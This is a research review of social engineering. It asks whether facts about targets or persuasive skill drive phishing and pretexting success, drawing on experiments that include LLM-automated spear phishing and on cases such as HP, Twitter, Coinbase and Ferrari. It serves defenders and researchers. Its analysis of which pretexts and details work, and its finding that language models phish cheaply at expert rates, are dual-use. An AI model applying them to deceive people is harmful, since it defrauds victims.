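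Many of the objections were unrelated to the recipient as an individual. Of 62 comments on the choice of email as the channel, 58 were negative. One participant would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an emailed link, and another would have expected a phone call. About three-quarters of the comments on what the message asked for were also negative, for example because staff at that workplace don't update accounts themselves. The model had the employer's name but no information about how the workplace operates. An attacker who knew which system the workplace uses to share files could have avoided several of these mistakes for every employee. Benenson and colleagues' Facebook result may also reflect how well the channel suited the message, since people are used to getting party pictures there. However, the two groups came from different universities,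 and the researchers did not assign people to channels at random.

A little arithmetic shows why an attacker might do well to leave a fact out. Suppose that a message works on 20% of people, that another correct detail would raise this to 25%, and that a wrong detail would ruin it. If the detail has probability *p* of being right, including it gives a success rate of *p* × 25%. This beats 20% only if *p* is above 80%. In general, if the message already succeeds at rate *s* and a correct detail would add *g*, the detail is worth including only if

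*p* > *s* / (*s* + *g*).

Now suppose the attacker adds several details they are certain of, and the success rate rises to 40%. If another correct detail would still add 5 points, it is worth adding only if it is more than 89% likely to be right. So the better a message already works, the surer the attacker must be of the next fact. These figures are invented, and the assumption that a wrong detail ruins the message is too harsh. In Indiana, more than half of the students gave their passwords to a message that a coding error had turned into nonsense. A milder penalty lowers the threshold, but the threshold still rises as the message gets better.

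The same arithmetic may partly explain why people with long public profiles clicked less on automated spear phishing at Braunschweig. It also suggests that the practitioners' rule that more information always helps holds for collecting information but not for using it. An attacker who knows more can check facts against each other and choose the safest, but putting them all into the email gives the target more chances to find a mistake.

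### One email for a whole group

If fit is what matters, an attacker may be able to get it from facts that are true of a whole group. An experiment with language models from 2024 is often cited as a demonstration of automated spear phishing, but it bears on this question too. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. They reported these click rates:

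- 12% for a lightly edited spam email about a research seminar
- 54% for an email by human experts
- 54% for emails that a language model wrote after searching the web for each recipient
- 56% for similar emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected

The experts wrote one email for their entire group of recipients. It invited students from any discipline to apply for work as research assistants, gave a deadline, and seemed to come from a researcher at a well-known university. Heiding and colleagues say that it included the recipient's name, although the example they print opens with just "Hi". Otherwise, the experts relied on their targets being students and researchers. The language model had information about each recipient's projects, interests and collaborators, but its emails did no better.

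With groups this small, the emails could easily differ in effectiveness despite their equal click rates. The 95% interval for the gap between the experts' email and the fully automated ones extends about 28 percentage points in either direction. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) call the two comparable in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, which is fair only in the sense that the experiment didn't find a difference.

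The two sets of emails also had different writers, since people wrote one and a model wrote the other. At Braunschweig, where a human and a model worked from the same facts, the human did much better. If Heiding and colleagues' experts had a similar advantage in writing, the individual facts may have helped the model a lot by letting it catch up. The experiment can't rule this out. But it does show that a good email based on group knowledge can get a high click rate without individual research, at least among volunteers who had signed up to receive what they thought were targeted marketing emails.

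Among volunteers who gave reasons, about 40% of those in the two language model groups said that the personal details had made them trust the email, while about 20% in the experts' group said something similar. People evidently notice and like individual details, but the click rates suggest that they may have clicked just as readily on an email that suited them for a more general reason.

Brachten (2025), a Utrecht University master's thesis, compared the two kinds of information more directly in a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm, using emails written by language models. Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email* names the firm as KPMG and lists the employee data as job title, department and office location. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual.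 Brachten had not expected this and suggests that too much personal detail can make people suspicious.

That is possible, but the individual facts were also rather dull. A genuine email from head office seldom tells readers their own job titles, so a message that does may sound odd without seeming intrusive. Francia and colleagues' participants also gained little from job titles and responsibilities. The thesis abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so Brachten's result is stronger evidence that individual tailoring sometimes fails to help than that organisational tailoring is generally better. His comparison with generic emails is harder to interpret because the abstract describes those emails as a historical benchmark, while the university's description of the study includes a randomised control group.

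Organisational tailoring did better on actions completed after the click. That agrees with Braun and colleagues' larger data set, where organisational facts had a bigger relative advantage in data entry than in clicks.

### What organisational and individual facts each add

Phishers use the recipient's name more often than any other single fact, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Bullee and colleagues found a gain from a personalised greeting, while Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz found no significant gain. In SpearSim, emails with the target's name did no better than emails without it, but emails that named the target's employer drew 15.9% more responses. Attackers chose which facts to include, so the employer result may partly reflect differences between the attackers who mentioned the employer and those who didn't.

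Benenson and colleagues suspect that the name can have a much larger effect. In an earlier study of theirs, 56% of email recipients clicked on a similar message about party pictures that greeted them by first name, compared with 20% for the New Year message, which did not. That 36-point gap is far bigger than any found in a randomised test of names. But the earlier message was also about a party "last week", which might fit anyone who had been out recently, while the later one was about one particular night. On Facebook, where again only the earlier message used a first name, the click rates were about the same (38% and 42.5%).

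The individual facts with the largest effects are about relationships. A friend's name raised the success rate most at Indiana, a coworker and shared project gave the clearest gain in Francia and colleagues' survey, and posing as a friend or coworker had the largest effect in SpearSim. A relationship gives the target a reason to trust the sender and often explains why the message was sent. A job title or birth date doesn't do either of these things unless somebody asks for it as proof of identity.

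The two kinds of information overlap. A staff directory is organisational information, but it also shows who works for whom, so an attacker who has one can pose as a plausible colleague of nearly anybody in the company without researching them individually. However, no company document lists friendships outside work.

Organisational facts are also easier to get right. If a fact about how the company pays its staff is correct, it is correct for everyone, so the attacker can check it once, whereas individual facts need checking for each person. Heiding and colleagues' search tool produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of their participants, found little about 8%, and described the wrong person in 4% of cases. The participants had already told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made them easier to identify. Organisational facts used to have the further advantage of taking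 less effort to gather, but automation has mostly removed it. Researching and writing to four people by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes per person, while their automated system did the same job for about four cents.

None of these experiments has randomly given the same writer organisational facts, individual facts, both or neither, with enough recipients to measure the differences. Until one does, it is reasonable to think that knowing the workplace is often enough for a large gain, and that most facts about an individual add little more unless they identify someone the target trusts. It is much less clear that organisational information is better in general.

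The answer also depends on how much the targets have in common. Heiding and colleagues warn that their experts' email would probably not work on a larger and more varied group, because it offered something that especially appealed to students and junior researchers. An attacker who needs any one victim in a payroll department can write for the whole department, but an attacker who needs a particular person may have to know something about that person. A message that suits most of their colleagues may not suit them.

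## How much do persuasion techniques and the attacker's talent add?

Persuasion techniques such as deadlines and appeals to authority have made little measurable difference to how well phishing emails work when the emails already suit the recipient's workplace, although the main experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. The evidence on talent is thinner and mixed. When amateurs write phishing emails, the personal traits researchers have measured hardly predict who succeeds. But people who lie face to face or on video differ a good deal in how believable they seem.

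### Field tests of authority, urgency and other techniques

To test a technique, researchers keep the attacker's information the same and change how the message pushes the recipient to act. *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks* (Wright, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the larger field experiments, in which researchers sent phishing messages to more than 2,600 people. Messages that relied on a made-up experience the sender and recipient had supposedly shared were less successful than others, while messages that left recipients feeling free to choose were more successful.

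The first of these results may depend on the accuracy of the message as much as on persuasion. Recipients can check a claim about their own past against their memory, so they can notice when an attacker invents a shared experience. An attacker who had found out about a real shared experience might get the opposite result.

Williams, Hinds and Joinson's *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018) used data from a much bigger campaign, which sent simulated spear phishing emails to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The researchers rated each email for authority and urgency, and found that employees clicked more often when an email contained signs of authority. The campaign used only nine different emails, though. With 62,000 recipients, the click rate for each email is very precise, but that doesn't help much to explain why one email did better than another, because the emails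 also differed in other ways. Braun and colleagues' data suggest that an email's topic alone can make a large difference.

Researchers don't agree on which techniques work best. Khadka and colleagues cite one study in which social proof was the most effective technique, and others in which it was among the least effective while authority, consistency and reciprocity did best. Some studies even disagree about whether a given technique helps or harms the attacker. One likely reason is that researchers can only test a technique such as authority through a specific message from a particular sender, and a demand from a chief executive may seem normal in one company and absurd in another.

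### Persuasion techniques inside a tailored message

If a technique's effect depends on the setting, it makes sense to test techniques in messages that already fit the workplace. In *Testing the effectiveness of tailored phishing techniques in industry and academia*, Burda, Chotza and colleagues (2020) did this with 747 employees of a European university and a large consultancy. The fullest account is in Burda's doctoral thesis, *Let the weakest link fail, but gracefully* (2024).

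Every employee received one email asking them to register their planned holiday hours. The security teams at both organisations helped make the email credible, and its signature and web address resembled the organisation's own. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the employee submitted a username and password on an imitation login page. They didn't check that the passwords were real.

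Burda and his colleagues randomly divided the employees into nine groups of 83. One group got the basic email. Four groups got the same email with a technique added to its text:

- **Authority:** the request came on behalf of the executive board.
- **Liking:** the sender wanted to take the employee's future plans into account.
- **Scarcity:** the employee had to reply by the end of the week.
- **Consistency:** the request followed up on a staff meeting, which was fictitious.

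The last four groups got emails that also made the technique more prominent. For authority, the researchers added the executive board's contact details. For liking, they greeted the employee by first name, and for scarcity and consistency they changed the subject line. These were the success rates:

| Technique | University, in the text | University, more prominent | Consultancy, in the text | Consultancy, more prominent |
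|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 11.4% | | 35.9% | |
| **Authority** | 11.4% | 25.0% | 41.0% | 20.5% |
| **Liking** | 13.6% | 18.2% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| **Scarcity** | 9.1% | 20.5% | 30.8% | 35.9% |
| **Consistency** | 15.9% | 13.6% | 20.5% | 20.5% |

Across both organisations, the basic email succeeded with 22.9% of employees. The success rate was 25.3% when the text added authority, 24.1% with liking, 19.3% with scarcity and 18.1% with consistency. Chance could explain all of these differences. The four techniques averaged 21.7%, about one percentage point below the basic email.

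The fictitious meeting did worst, mostly because of its results at the consultancy, where it succeeded with 8 of 39 employees, compared with 14 of 39 for the basic email. This could also be chance, but it resembles Wright and colleagues' result for invented shared experiences.

### What the null result can and can't show

Burda and colleagues conclude that tailoring greatly weakens the effect of traditional persuasion techniques, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Every email in it was tailored, so they couldn't test whether the same techniques worked better in untailored emails. They could only compare their results with those of earlier studies, which conflict.

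Earlier studies are also a poor substitute for the missing comparison because researchers use words like "targeted" loosely. Elsewhere in the thesis, Burda reviews 169 papers and finds that some experiments described as targeted used messages with nothing specific to the recipients.

The groups were also small, with 83 people in each. Authority would have had to raise the success rate from 23% to about 43% for the experiment to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, which includes 1.8, the gain from automated research among comparable people at Braunschweig. So this experiment doesn't show that authority adds less than research does.

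Averaging the four techniques gives a more precise estimate, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 9. That range includes the smaller gains from target research but excludes the largest, such as the 56 points at Indiana.

The strength of the techniques also matters, and each consisted of only a few extra words. The remark about taking somebody's plans into account was meant to invoke liking, but it gave the employee hardly any reason to like the sender. An email that seems to come from the employer already carries some authority, so mentioning the executive board may have added little. Tailoring might usually leave less for techniques to add, because a story that suits the workplace already supplies much of the authority or urgency.

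Tu and colleagues' telephone experiment somewhat supports the idea that technique matters less than the story, since threats and promises of money tricked about equal numbers of people. But neither experiment tested forceful persuasion. A caller who argues with a reluctant clerk for ten minutes can apply far more pressure than a sentence in an email or a recording.

### The same change helped in one organisation and hurt in the other

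In Burda and colleagues' study, the odds of success rose by at most 2.6 times when the attacker's delivery of a technique changed. This happened when the university's employees saw the executive board's contact details. The success rate rose 2.2 times, from 5 of 44 employees to 11 of 44, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio includes no effect. The paper's claim that delivery can boost success by up to three times therefore overstates the result.

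The same contact details halved the success rate at the consultancy, from 16 of 39 employees to 8 of 39. The difference between the two organisations is harder to attribute to chance than either result alone. The odds ratio at the university was about 7 times that at the consultancy, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 to 32. The difference still calls for some caution, because it was the most striking of four such comparisons and one of the four was likely to look impressive.

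If the reversal is real, choosing the right technique depends partly on researching the organisation. Burda suggests that a prominent technique can either persuade more people or attract scrutiny, and that some organisations don't normally address staff by first name in official emails. The reversal would also explain why making the technique more prominent barely changed the overall success rate across several organisations, from 21.7% to 22.6%.

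The choice of target made a bigger and more reliable difference than any technique. The success rate was 30% at the consultancy and 15% at the university, even though the consultancy regularly trains its staff with simulated phishing and the university had no such training. Part of this gap arose because the analysis left out 64 consultancy employees who proved immune to the holiday story. If none of them submitted a password, including them would lower the consultancy's rate to about 25%. Within the university, 20% of junior staff submitted a password, compared with 10% of senior staff. An attacker who knew which employees were junior could therefore have doubled the success rate by sending the same email to them instead of to senior staff.

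### Writers who know nothing about their targets

Some people might use the same techniques better than others. The most direct way to test for this talent is to give many attackers the same information. Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018), in *Creative Persuasion*, recruited 105 people online to write phishing emails and gave them no information about the targets.

Each writer received one real phishing email from a set of ten as an example and then wrote eight more, either revising the previous one or starting again each time. After each email, they reported which of 14 strategies they had used, such as setting a deadline or posing as a friend. Another 340 people, who thought they were in a study of how people manage email, then handled ten of these phishing emails and ten genuine ones on behalf of a fictional office manager. They chose one of five actions for each email, from responding immediately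 to deleting it and blocking the sender.

Before their attackers wrote any emails, Rajivan and Gonzalez gave them a common creativity test, with two minutes to list uses for a plank of wood. People who listed more uses, or described them in more detail, made more changes to their phishing emails, but recipients weren't any more likely to respond. The number of changes didn't predict success either. In SpearSim, emails with more edits did better. The results differ perhaps because Rajivan and Gonzalez paid their writers partly by the number of characters they changed, so some may have made changes just to earn the money.

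Writers who kept to a few strategies did better than writers who tried many. Rajivan and Gonzalez suggest that attackers succeed when they discover an effective strategy and keep working at it. However, their writers couldn't discover which strategies were effective. After each email, the simulation showed them whether they had earned a large reward for persuading somebody, but it gave this reward at random to writers who had made at least 50 edits, and real recipients saw the emails only later. Persistence may still help, for example because a writer gets better at one kind of message.

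The choice of strategy also mattered. Recipients were more likely to respond to emails that reported a problem, claimed a shared interest, posed as a friend or presented a notification. They were less likely to respond to special offers, a cheerful tone or illegal goods, and deadlines made no clear difference. Rajivan and Gonzalez also count authority among the successful strategies. The evidence for it is weaker than for the others, because its estimated effect is less than twice its standard error.

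Several of these strategies are closer to pretexts than to persuasion techniques. Posing as a friend, for example, is a choice of whom to impersonate, and it added only about a fifth of a point on the five-point response scale. The apparent sender seemed to make a much larger difference in SpearSim, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different measures. Still, posing as a friend is plausibly more useful to attackers who can find out who the target's friends are.

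### Did personality or writing talent matter?

Rajivan and Gonzalez also measured three personality traits that psychologists call the dark triad: Machiavellianism (a tendency towards calculated manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. The results are in a separate paper, Curtis, Rajivan and colleagues' *Phishing attempts among the dark triad* (2018). If a manipulative personality makes someone a better social engineer, these traits should predict who succeeds.

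Machiavellian writers put more work into the body of their emails, while narcissistic and psychopathic writers put in less, but none of the traits predicted how recipients would respond. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect. A writer who scored one point higher on the five-point Machiavellianism scale would probably have raised or lowered the average response by less than a quarter of a point.

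Recipients' traits mattered more. Those who scored higher in narcissism or psychopathy were more willing to respond to phishing, and people who were suspicious of genuine emails were also suspicious of phishing. Curtis and colleagues think most recipients applied a general level of suspicion to all their mail and were not very good at telling phishing from genuine emails.

The writers may still have differed in skill, since a creativity test and a personality questionnaire can both miss a talent for deception. Curtis and colleagues estimate that 11.8% of the variation in responses comes from who wrote the email, whatever the reason. Another 12.8% comes from differences between emails by the same writer, and the remaining three-quarters comes from the recipients and chance.

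A share of 11.8% could matter a lot to an attacker. In the fitted model, writers typically differed from the average by about half a point on the five-point scale. That is more than twice the estimated benefit of any single strategy, and slightly more than the 0.4-point gap between the average phishing email and the average genuine one. So recipients would have been about as willing to respond to a moderately good writer's phishing emails as to genuine ones.

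But some of this difference between writers comes from the example email they were randomly assigned rather than from skill. Those who started from a work-related or social email did better than those who started from a special offer or a password warning. Rajivan and Gonzalez's figures imply that the example accounts for about 15% of the variation in writers' average scores, after allowing for chance, which is more than creativity, persistence and the range of strategies explain combined.

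A second problem is that the writers could revise the same email eight times. If someone had one good idea at the start and kept it, all their emails would do well, and the analysis would attribute this to the writer. To test whether the skill is stable, researchers would need to have the same people write about several unrelated stories.

However, the study may understate how much talent varies among real attackers. It tested only writing, and its writers were ordinary people paid a few dollars at most, so the group may have included no exceptional con artists.

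### People who seem honest when they lie

The strongest evidence for talent comes from research on lying. Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, combined 247 samples of people who judged whether strangers were telling the truth. The judges differed very little in their ability to detect lies, and even the best scores could be explained by luck. The speakers differed much more, both in how easy their lies were to detect and in how credible they seemed whether or not they were lying. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the liar's credibility affects the outcome more than any other difference between individuals.

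Levine, Serota and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of this credibility directly in *Sender Demeanor*. They chose speakers by how honest they looked, which has little to do with actual honesty. In some conditions the liars looked dishonest and the truth-tellers looked honest, and in others this was reversed. Whether the speakers' appearance matched their honesty explained as much as 98% of the variation in how accurately people detected lies.

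The 98% figure overstates how much demeanour matters among ordinary speakers, because it comes from comparing the most and least honest-looking people and leaves out the many in between. Even so, the two papers together are strong evidence that some people deceive better than others when given the same information.

This kind of talent seems most useful to an attacker who telephones or visits, because the recipient of an email can't see a calm face or hear a confident voice. It may also matter less when the target can check something, such as an account number. By contrast, judges in lie-detection experiments usually watch a stranger make a statement and have little to go on except the stranger's behavior.

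These experiments compare skilled and unskilled liars who have done no research, which covers two of the four cells needed to test research against skill. They show that skill can make a big difference among such liars. They don't show whether an honest-looking liar without information would beat an awkward one who has it, and the strong form of the practitioners' claim depends on that comparison. Criminals who hire callers presumably think a good voice is worth something, but they may also give those callers information.

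### Persuading well and choosing the right fact

In Czybik and colleagues' study at Braunschweig, a human expert got a click rate of 24% and language models got about 10%, using the same public information. The study didn't establish whether the expert was more persuasive or chose better facts.

Other results suggest that a better choice of facts is the somewhat more likely explanation. When researchers have varied the persuasion techniques in tailored messages, the effects have been too small to detect, while the choice of story has often mattered a great deal. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, a model did as well as human experts, but this is weaker support because the model had more information.

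A further, fairly inexpensive experiment could separate the two explanations. The expert would read about each person and mark the one or two facts worth using, and a model would write the email from those facts alone. If the click rate rose to about 24%, the expert's advantage would come from choosing facts, and if it stayed near 10%, from the writing.

The ability to choose facts counts as attacker skill, because two attackers with the same file on a target could differ in it. But the skill is useless without a file, so a defender who hides information about employees would also remove much of its benefit. An attacker's honest-looking face would still work as well as before.

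Scores from the DEF CON contests can't settle the question, because contestants make their calls with facts they found themselves. Even a weak relationship between research scores and call scores would be hard to interpret. It could mean that talent on the phone matters more than research, or that the judges gave points for facts that were no use in a call. It could also be luck, because one contestant may reach a helpful receptionist while another reaches somebody who has just had security training.

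## What did the attackers know in documented pretexting and fraud cases?

The attackers in five well-documented cases all knew something about their targets. A few barely had to persuade anyone, because a single number served as proof of identity. Others had plenty of information but still had to talk somebody into doing something unusual.

### Phone records in exchange for a Social Security number

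In 2005 and 2006, investigators working for the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) tried to find out who was leaking boardroom business to reporters. To see who had been phoning whom, contractors posed as the account holders and got their records from the phone companies. HP admitted in its *Current Report of Material Events or Corporate Changes*, filed on September 6, 2006, that a contractor had used pretexting "in some cases". Representative Tammy Baldwin said at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing that the investigation covered at least seven directors, nine journalists and two employees, as well as some of their relatives (*Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal*, hearing transcript, 2006).

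The contractors were given the phone numbers and Social Security numbers of the people they impersonated. HP had hired a security consultancy, which engaged Action Research Group (ARG), a Florida investigation firm that paid the contractors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner, Employee And Contractor Of Private Investigative Firm Sentenced* (2012) explains that ARG required its clients to supply the complete Social Security number of anyone whose phone records they wanted. The contractors then contacted the phone company online or by phone and gave all or part of the number to pass as the customer.

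One contractor, Bryan Wagner, pleaded guilty in 2007. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he admitted using a Wall Street Journal reporter's Social Security number to open an online phone account in the reporter's name and access the reporter's call records. Wagner didn't need to persuade anyone at the phone company. This may not strictly count as social engineering, because he deceived a website rather than a person.

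Accounts differ on how much talking a contractor did to get the phone records of Tom Perkins, an HP director who had resigned. Fortune (2006) reported an allegation that the contractor typed Perkins's phone number and the last four digits of his Social Security number into a web form. In Redmond Channel Partner's *HP Chairwoman Under Scrutiny After Probe* (2006), Perkins's lawyer, Viet Dinh, said the contractor used the digits to open an online account, then phoned AT&T, impersonated Perkins, and asked for two months of call records to be sent to a free email address. The phone call would have taken some nerve, but in both versions the contractor got past the identity check with the same four digits.

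ARG's income also suggests that the work didn't require rare talent, since someone exceptionally good at deception could probably have earned more elsewhere. The owner and his son agreed that the firm grossed between $20,000 and $30,000 from pretexting, and they admitted obtaining confidential information on at least 33 people. That comes to about $900 a person at most, and ARG had to pay its contractors out of it.

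In another September 2006 filing, HP listed getting call records through pretexting separately from using Social Security numbers to get them that way, so the contractors may have got some of the records without the numbers.

### When the caller lacks the password

James Rapp, a data broker whose company had earned over a million dollars a year, told Congress in June 2006 that a Social Security number was all anybody needed to get private phone records (Dimsdale, 2006, *Congressional hearings on data brokers*). Some customers had more protection. Adam Yuzuk, who was suing his former business partners, put a password on his mobile phone account after he discovered that someone had been getting his records. His carrier, Cingular, also flagged the account so that staff would deal only with him. An investigation firm hired by the partners still got his records again.

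Yuzuk told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that Cingular first suggested he had accidentally revealed the password. The company later believed that the investigator had called repeatedly until a sympathetic employee let him through. Yuzuk's own guess, which he called speculation, was that the caller claimed to have forgotten the password and offered Yuzuk's address and Social Security number instead.

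If either explanation is right, persistence made up for a missing fact. A website would have rejected a wrong password every time, but an employee could make an exception. Attackers can also try many employees. If one employee in 20 would make the exception, a caller who reaches a different employee each time has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 calls. The caller needs patience and a tolerance for rejection, but doesn't need to be more persuasive than average.

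So whether skill can replace information depends partly on whether a person or software does the checking. An attacker has to give software the correct fact, but a caller who knows most of the answers can try to persuade a person with the power to waive the rule to excuse the missing ones.

### The question that Ferrari's impostor couldn't answer

In July 2024, an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition and a confidentiality agreement he would have to sign. In a phone call, a voice that sounded like Vigna's, including his southern Italian accent, then asked for help with a currency transaction. The executive said he needed to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly. Lepido (2024) reported the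 episode in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, citing unnamed people familiar with it. Ferrari declined to comment.

The impostor knew what Vigna looked and sounded like, which executive to approach, and how to reach him. Pictures and recordings of the head of a large public company are easy to find, and the story about a secret acquisition could have suited almost any such company. But the messages came from an unfamiliar number and showed an unfamiliar profile picture. The caller had to spend part of the conversation explaining that he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential.

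The attack seems to have failed because of both a flaw in the performance and a gap in the information. The executive was suspicious before he asked his question, and he had noticed that the voice sounded slightly mechanical. He might never have asked if the imitation had been perfect, but he might still have refused to go ahead even if the impostor had known the title of the book.

Imitation does sometimes work. Lepido also mentions an unnamed multinational that lost HK$200 million ($26 million) after fraudsters faked its chief financial officer and other people in a video call with an employee in Hong Kong. A similar attempt to impersonate Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising company WPP, failed. Lepido doesn't report what the fraudsters in either case knew about the people they called, so we can't tell whether better information made the difference.

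### Why some facts are better proof than others

A Social Security number and a book recommendation are both personal facts, but they differ greatly as proof of identity. A correct answer multiplies the odds that a caller is genuine by

*g* / *i*,

where *g* is the chance that the real person would know the answer and *i* is the chance that an impostor would. Suppose that 95% of customers know the last four digits of their own Social Security number. If only 5% of impostors know them, a correct answer makes the odds 19 times as high. But ARG insisted on having the number before its contractors started, so for them *i* was close to 100%. A correct answer from one of them was no evidence at all that he was the customer.

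Vigna's recommendation was only a few days old, and perhaps very few people knew about it. If, to use invented figures, the real Vigna had a 90% chance of remembering the book and an impostor had a 1% chance of naming it, a correct answer would have made the odds that he was really Vigna 90 times as high. A Social Security number is weaker evidence of identity, because people give the same number to employers, banks and phone companies throughout their lives, and an attacker can get it from any of them.

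Colleagues can ask each other about recent conversations, but phone company staff can't do this with customers, because they have never met most of them. Large organisations therefore tend to rely on facts they can store for every customer, and anyone who gets into those records can learn them all at once.

### Customer data from Coinbase's support staff

On May 15, 2025, the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to steal customer data. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase suffers data breach, exposing customer information to hackers* (2025) reports that the stolen data included names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, partly hidden bank account numbers, and images of identity documents. The breach affected fewer than 1% of the customers who made transactions in a month, according to SecurityInfoWatch's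 *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025), but that could still be a lot of people because Coinbase has more than 100 million customers.

According to *Coinbase says hackers bribed staff to steal customer data* (Dissent, 2025), the person who contacted Coinbase about the theft also claimed to have internal documents about its customer-service and account-management systems. If so, the criminals had both facts about individual customers and documents that could have helped a caller sound like a member of Coinbase's staff.

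Coinbase said the criminals wanted the data for social engineering. They had not obtained passwords or private keys, the secret codes that control a customer's cryptocurrency, so they couldn't take the money directly. Someone had to contact the customers and trick them into handing it over.

These criminals had to convince customers that they were calling from Coinbase, whereas HP's contractors had to convince a phone company that they were the customer. Coinbase's customers had no official procedure for checking who was calling. Many people would probably trust a caller who already knew their address and part of their bank account number, since a stranger shouldn't know these things. The data also helped the criminals choose their targets, because everybody in the stolen files had a Coinbase account. It included the last four digits of customers' Social Security numbers, the same detail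 that reportedly opened Perkins's phone records, so the criminals could also have used it to impersonate customers to other companies.

Even with all this information, the criminals must have needed a good deal of persuasion. A customer who believes that the caller works for Coinbase may still hesitate to move money or reveal a secret. It's hard to say how often the attempts succeeded. Coinbase promised to reimburse customers who lost funds this way (Crouse, 2025, *‘Expect Imposters’ Coinbase Tells Customers Whose Information Was Exposed in Data Breach*). Fortune (2025) gives the likely cost as $180 million to $400 million, but that covers repairs as well as reimbursement. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many customers the criminals approached but failed to deceive.

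In February, before Coinbase disclosed the problem, a researcher known as zachxbt warned that scammers were taking tens of millions of dollars from its users every month, according to Molly White's newsletter. Victims had reported that the scammers seemed to have private Coinbase data. This suggests that the data was useful, although victims are more likely to remember and report a scam if the caller knew something surprising about them.

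The bribes are some evidence that the criminals valued information, but only weak evidence of how much. White cites reports that the support agents earned less than $5,000 a year, so the bribes may have been small. The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay, so they had another use for the data besides deceiving customers.

### A VPN problem that everybody had

In July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others and used them to promote a cryptocurrency scam. They had phoned Twitter employees, claimed to be from the company's IT department, and directed them to a fake copy of its login page. SecurityWeek reports that the hackers targeted 130 accounts and changed the passwords of 45. According to a JD Supra summary of the New York Department of Financial Services' report on the attack, four employees gave up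 their login details and the fraud caused losses of at least $118,000.

The callers said there was a problem with the VPN, the software that connects staff to the company's network from home. According to SC Media, the department concluded that this pretext was believable because Twitter's employees were all using the VPN for work and routinely had trouble with it.

The VPN trouble was a useful fact about the workplace, but learning it took hardly any research. In the first summer of the pandemic, staff at many companies were working from home, and a caller could have guessed that some of them were having problems with their VPN. The same story would have fitted most of those companies, much as the New Year's Eve party in Benenson and colleagues' experiment fitted many students by chance.

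The hackers also appear to have researched employees' job titles and functions to impersonate the IT department better. The calls may have taught them more about how Twitter worked, in which case each failed call could have improved the next. According to SecurityWeek, they also used personal information to gain employees' trust. The hackers used both this information and the VPN story, so it's unclear how much the information helped.

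The callers still needed some skill at persuasion. An employee on a live call can ask questions, and may stop trusting a caller who sounds nervous or confused. Some employees became suspicious and reported the calls, while at least one believed the caller. The callers told much the same story each time, so the difference may have depended more on the employee or on luck than on what the callers knew. In Curtis and colleagues' phishing simulation, too, chance and differences among recipients accounted for most of the variation in responses.

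### Money that Google and Facebook really owed

Between about 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained over $120 million from two US internet companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* doesn't name them, but CyberScoop identifies them as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million. Both bought servers and other components from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer. ITPro's *Fraudster pays $49.7m back to Facebook and Google* reports that Quanta's name came out after Rimasauskas's arrest in 2017, and that a Lithuanian court order identified the two victims.

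Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the supplier and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees at Google and Facebook then received emails that seemed to come from the supplier's staff and told them to send the money their companies owed the supplier to the new accounts.

The crucial information was that both companies regularly made very large payments to this supplier. Prosecutors didn't say how Rimasauskas learned this. He may not have needed inside help, because a business relationship of that size is hard to keep secret, but he also had to get his emails to people who could act on them. Knowing about the payments let him choose companies that owed large sums he could redirect, and tell their employees a story that fitted what they were expecting.

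The Justice Department says that Rimasauskas's emails redirected money the companies owed for legitimate goods and services. If so, the employees were right that their company owed the money, and Rimasauskas had to deceive them only about where to send it. People often describe the case as one of false invoices, and CyberScoop says that he sent the companies fraudulent invoices. That description makes the deception sound harder than it was, because an employee who gets an invoice for goods that nobody ordered has to be deceived about the whole debt.

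The Justice Department mentions forged invoices in a different part of the scheme, in which Rimasauskas had them submitted to banks, along with forged contracts and letters, to explain the large transfers. The documents appeared to be signed by the companies' executives and carried imitations of their corporate stamps. This took preparation and skill at forgery, but not charm or quick answers to awkward questions. Good information about the companies was also not enough on its own, because he needed the banks to process the money.

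### How much persuasion each attack still needed

| Case | What the attackers knew | How they learned it | What they used it for | Persuasion still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hewlett-Packard, 2005–06** | Phone numbers and all or part of Social Security numbers | Clients had to supply them | Passing an identity check | None online, some by phone |
| **Twitter, 2020** | Common VPN trouble, job titles and functions | Research, possibly earlier calls and guesswork | Making the story fit | A convincing live call |
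| **Google and Facebook, 2013–15** | Large regular payments to one supplier | Not established | Choosing targets and making the story fit | Little with employees, but forged papers for banks |
| **Coinbase, disclosed 2025** | Contact details, partial account and Social Security numbers, identity documents | Bribed support agents | Choosing targets and posing as the company | Probably a good deal |
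| **Ferrari, 2024** | The chief executive's voice and appearance, how to reach a colleague | Probably public sources in part | Making the story fit | More than the caller managed |

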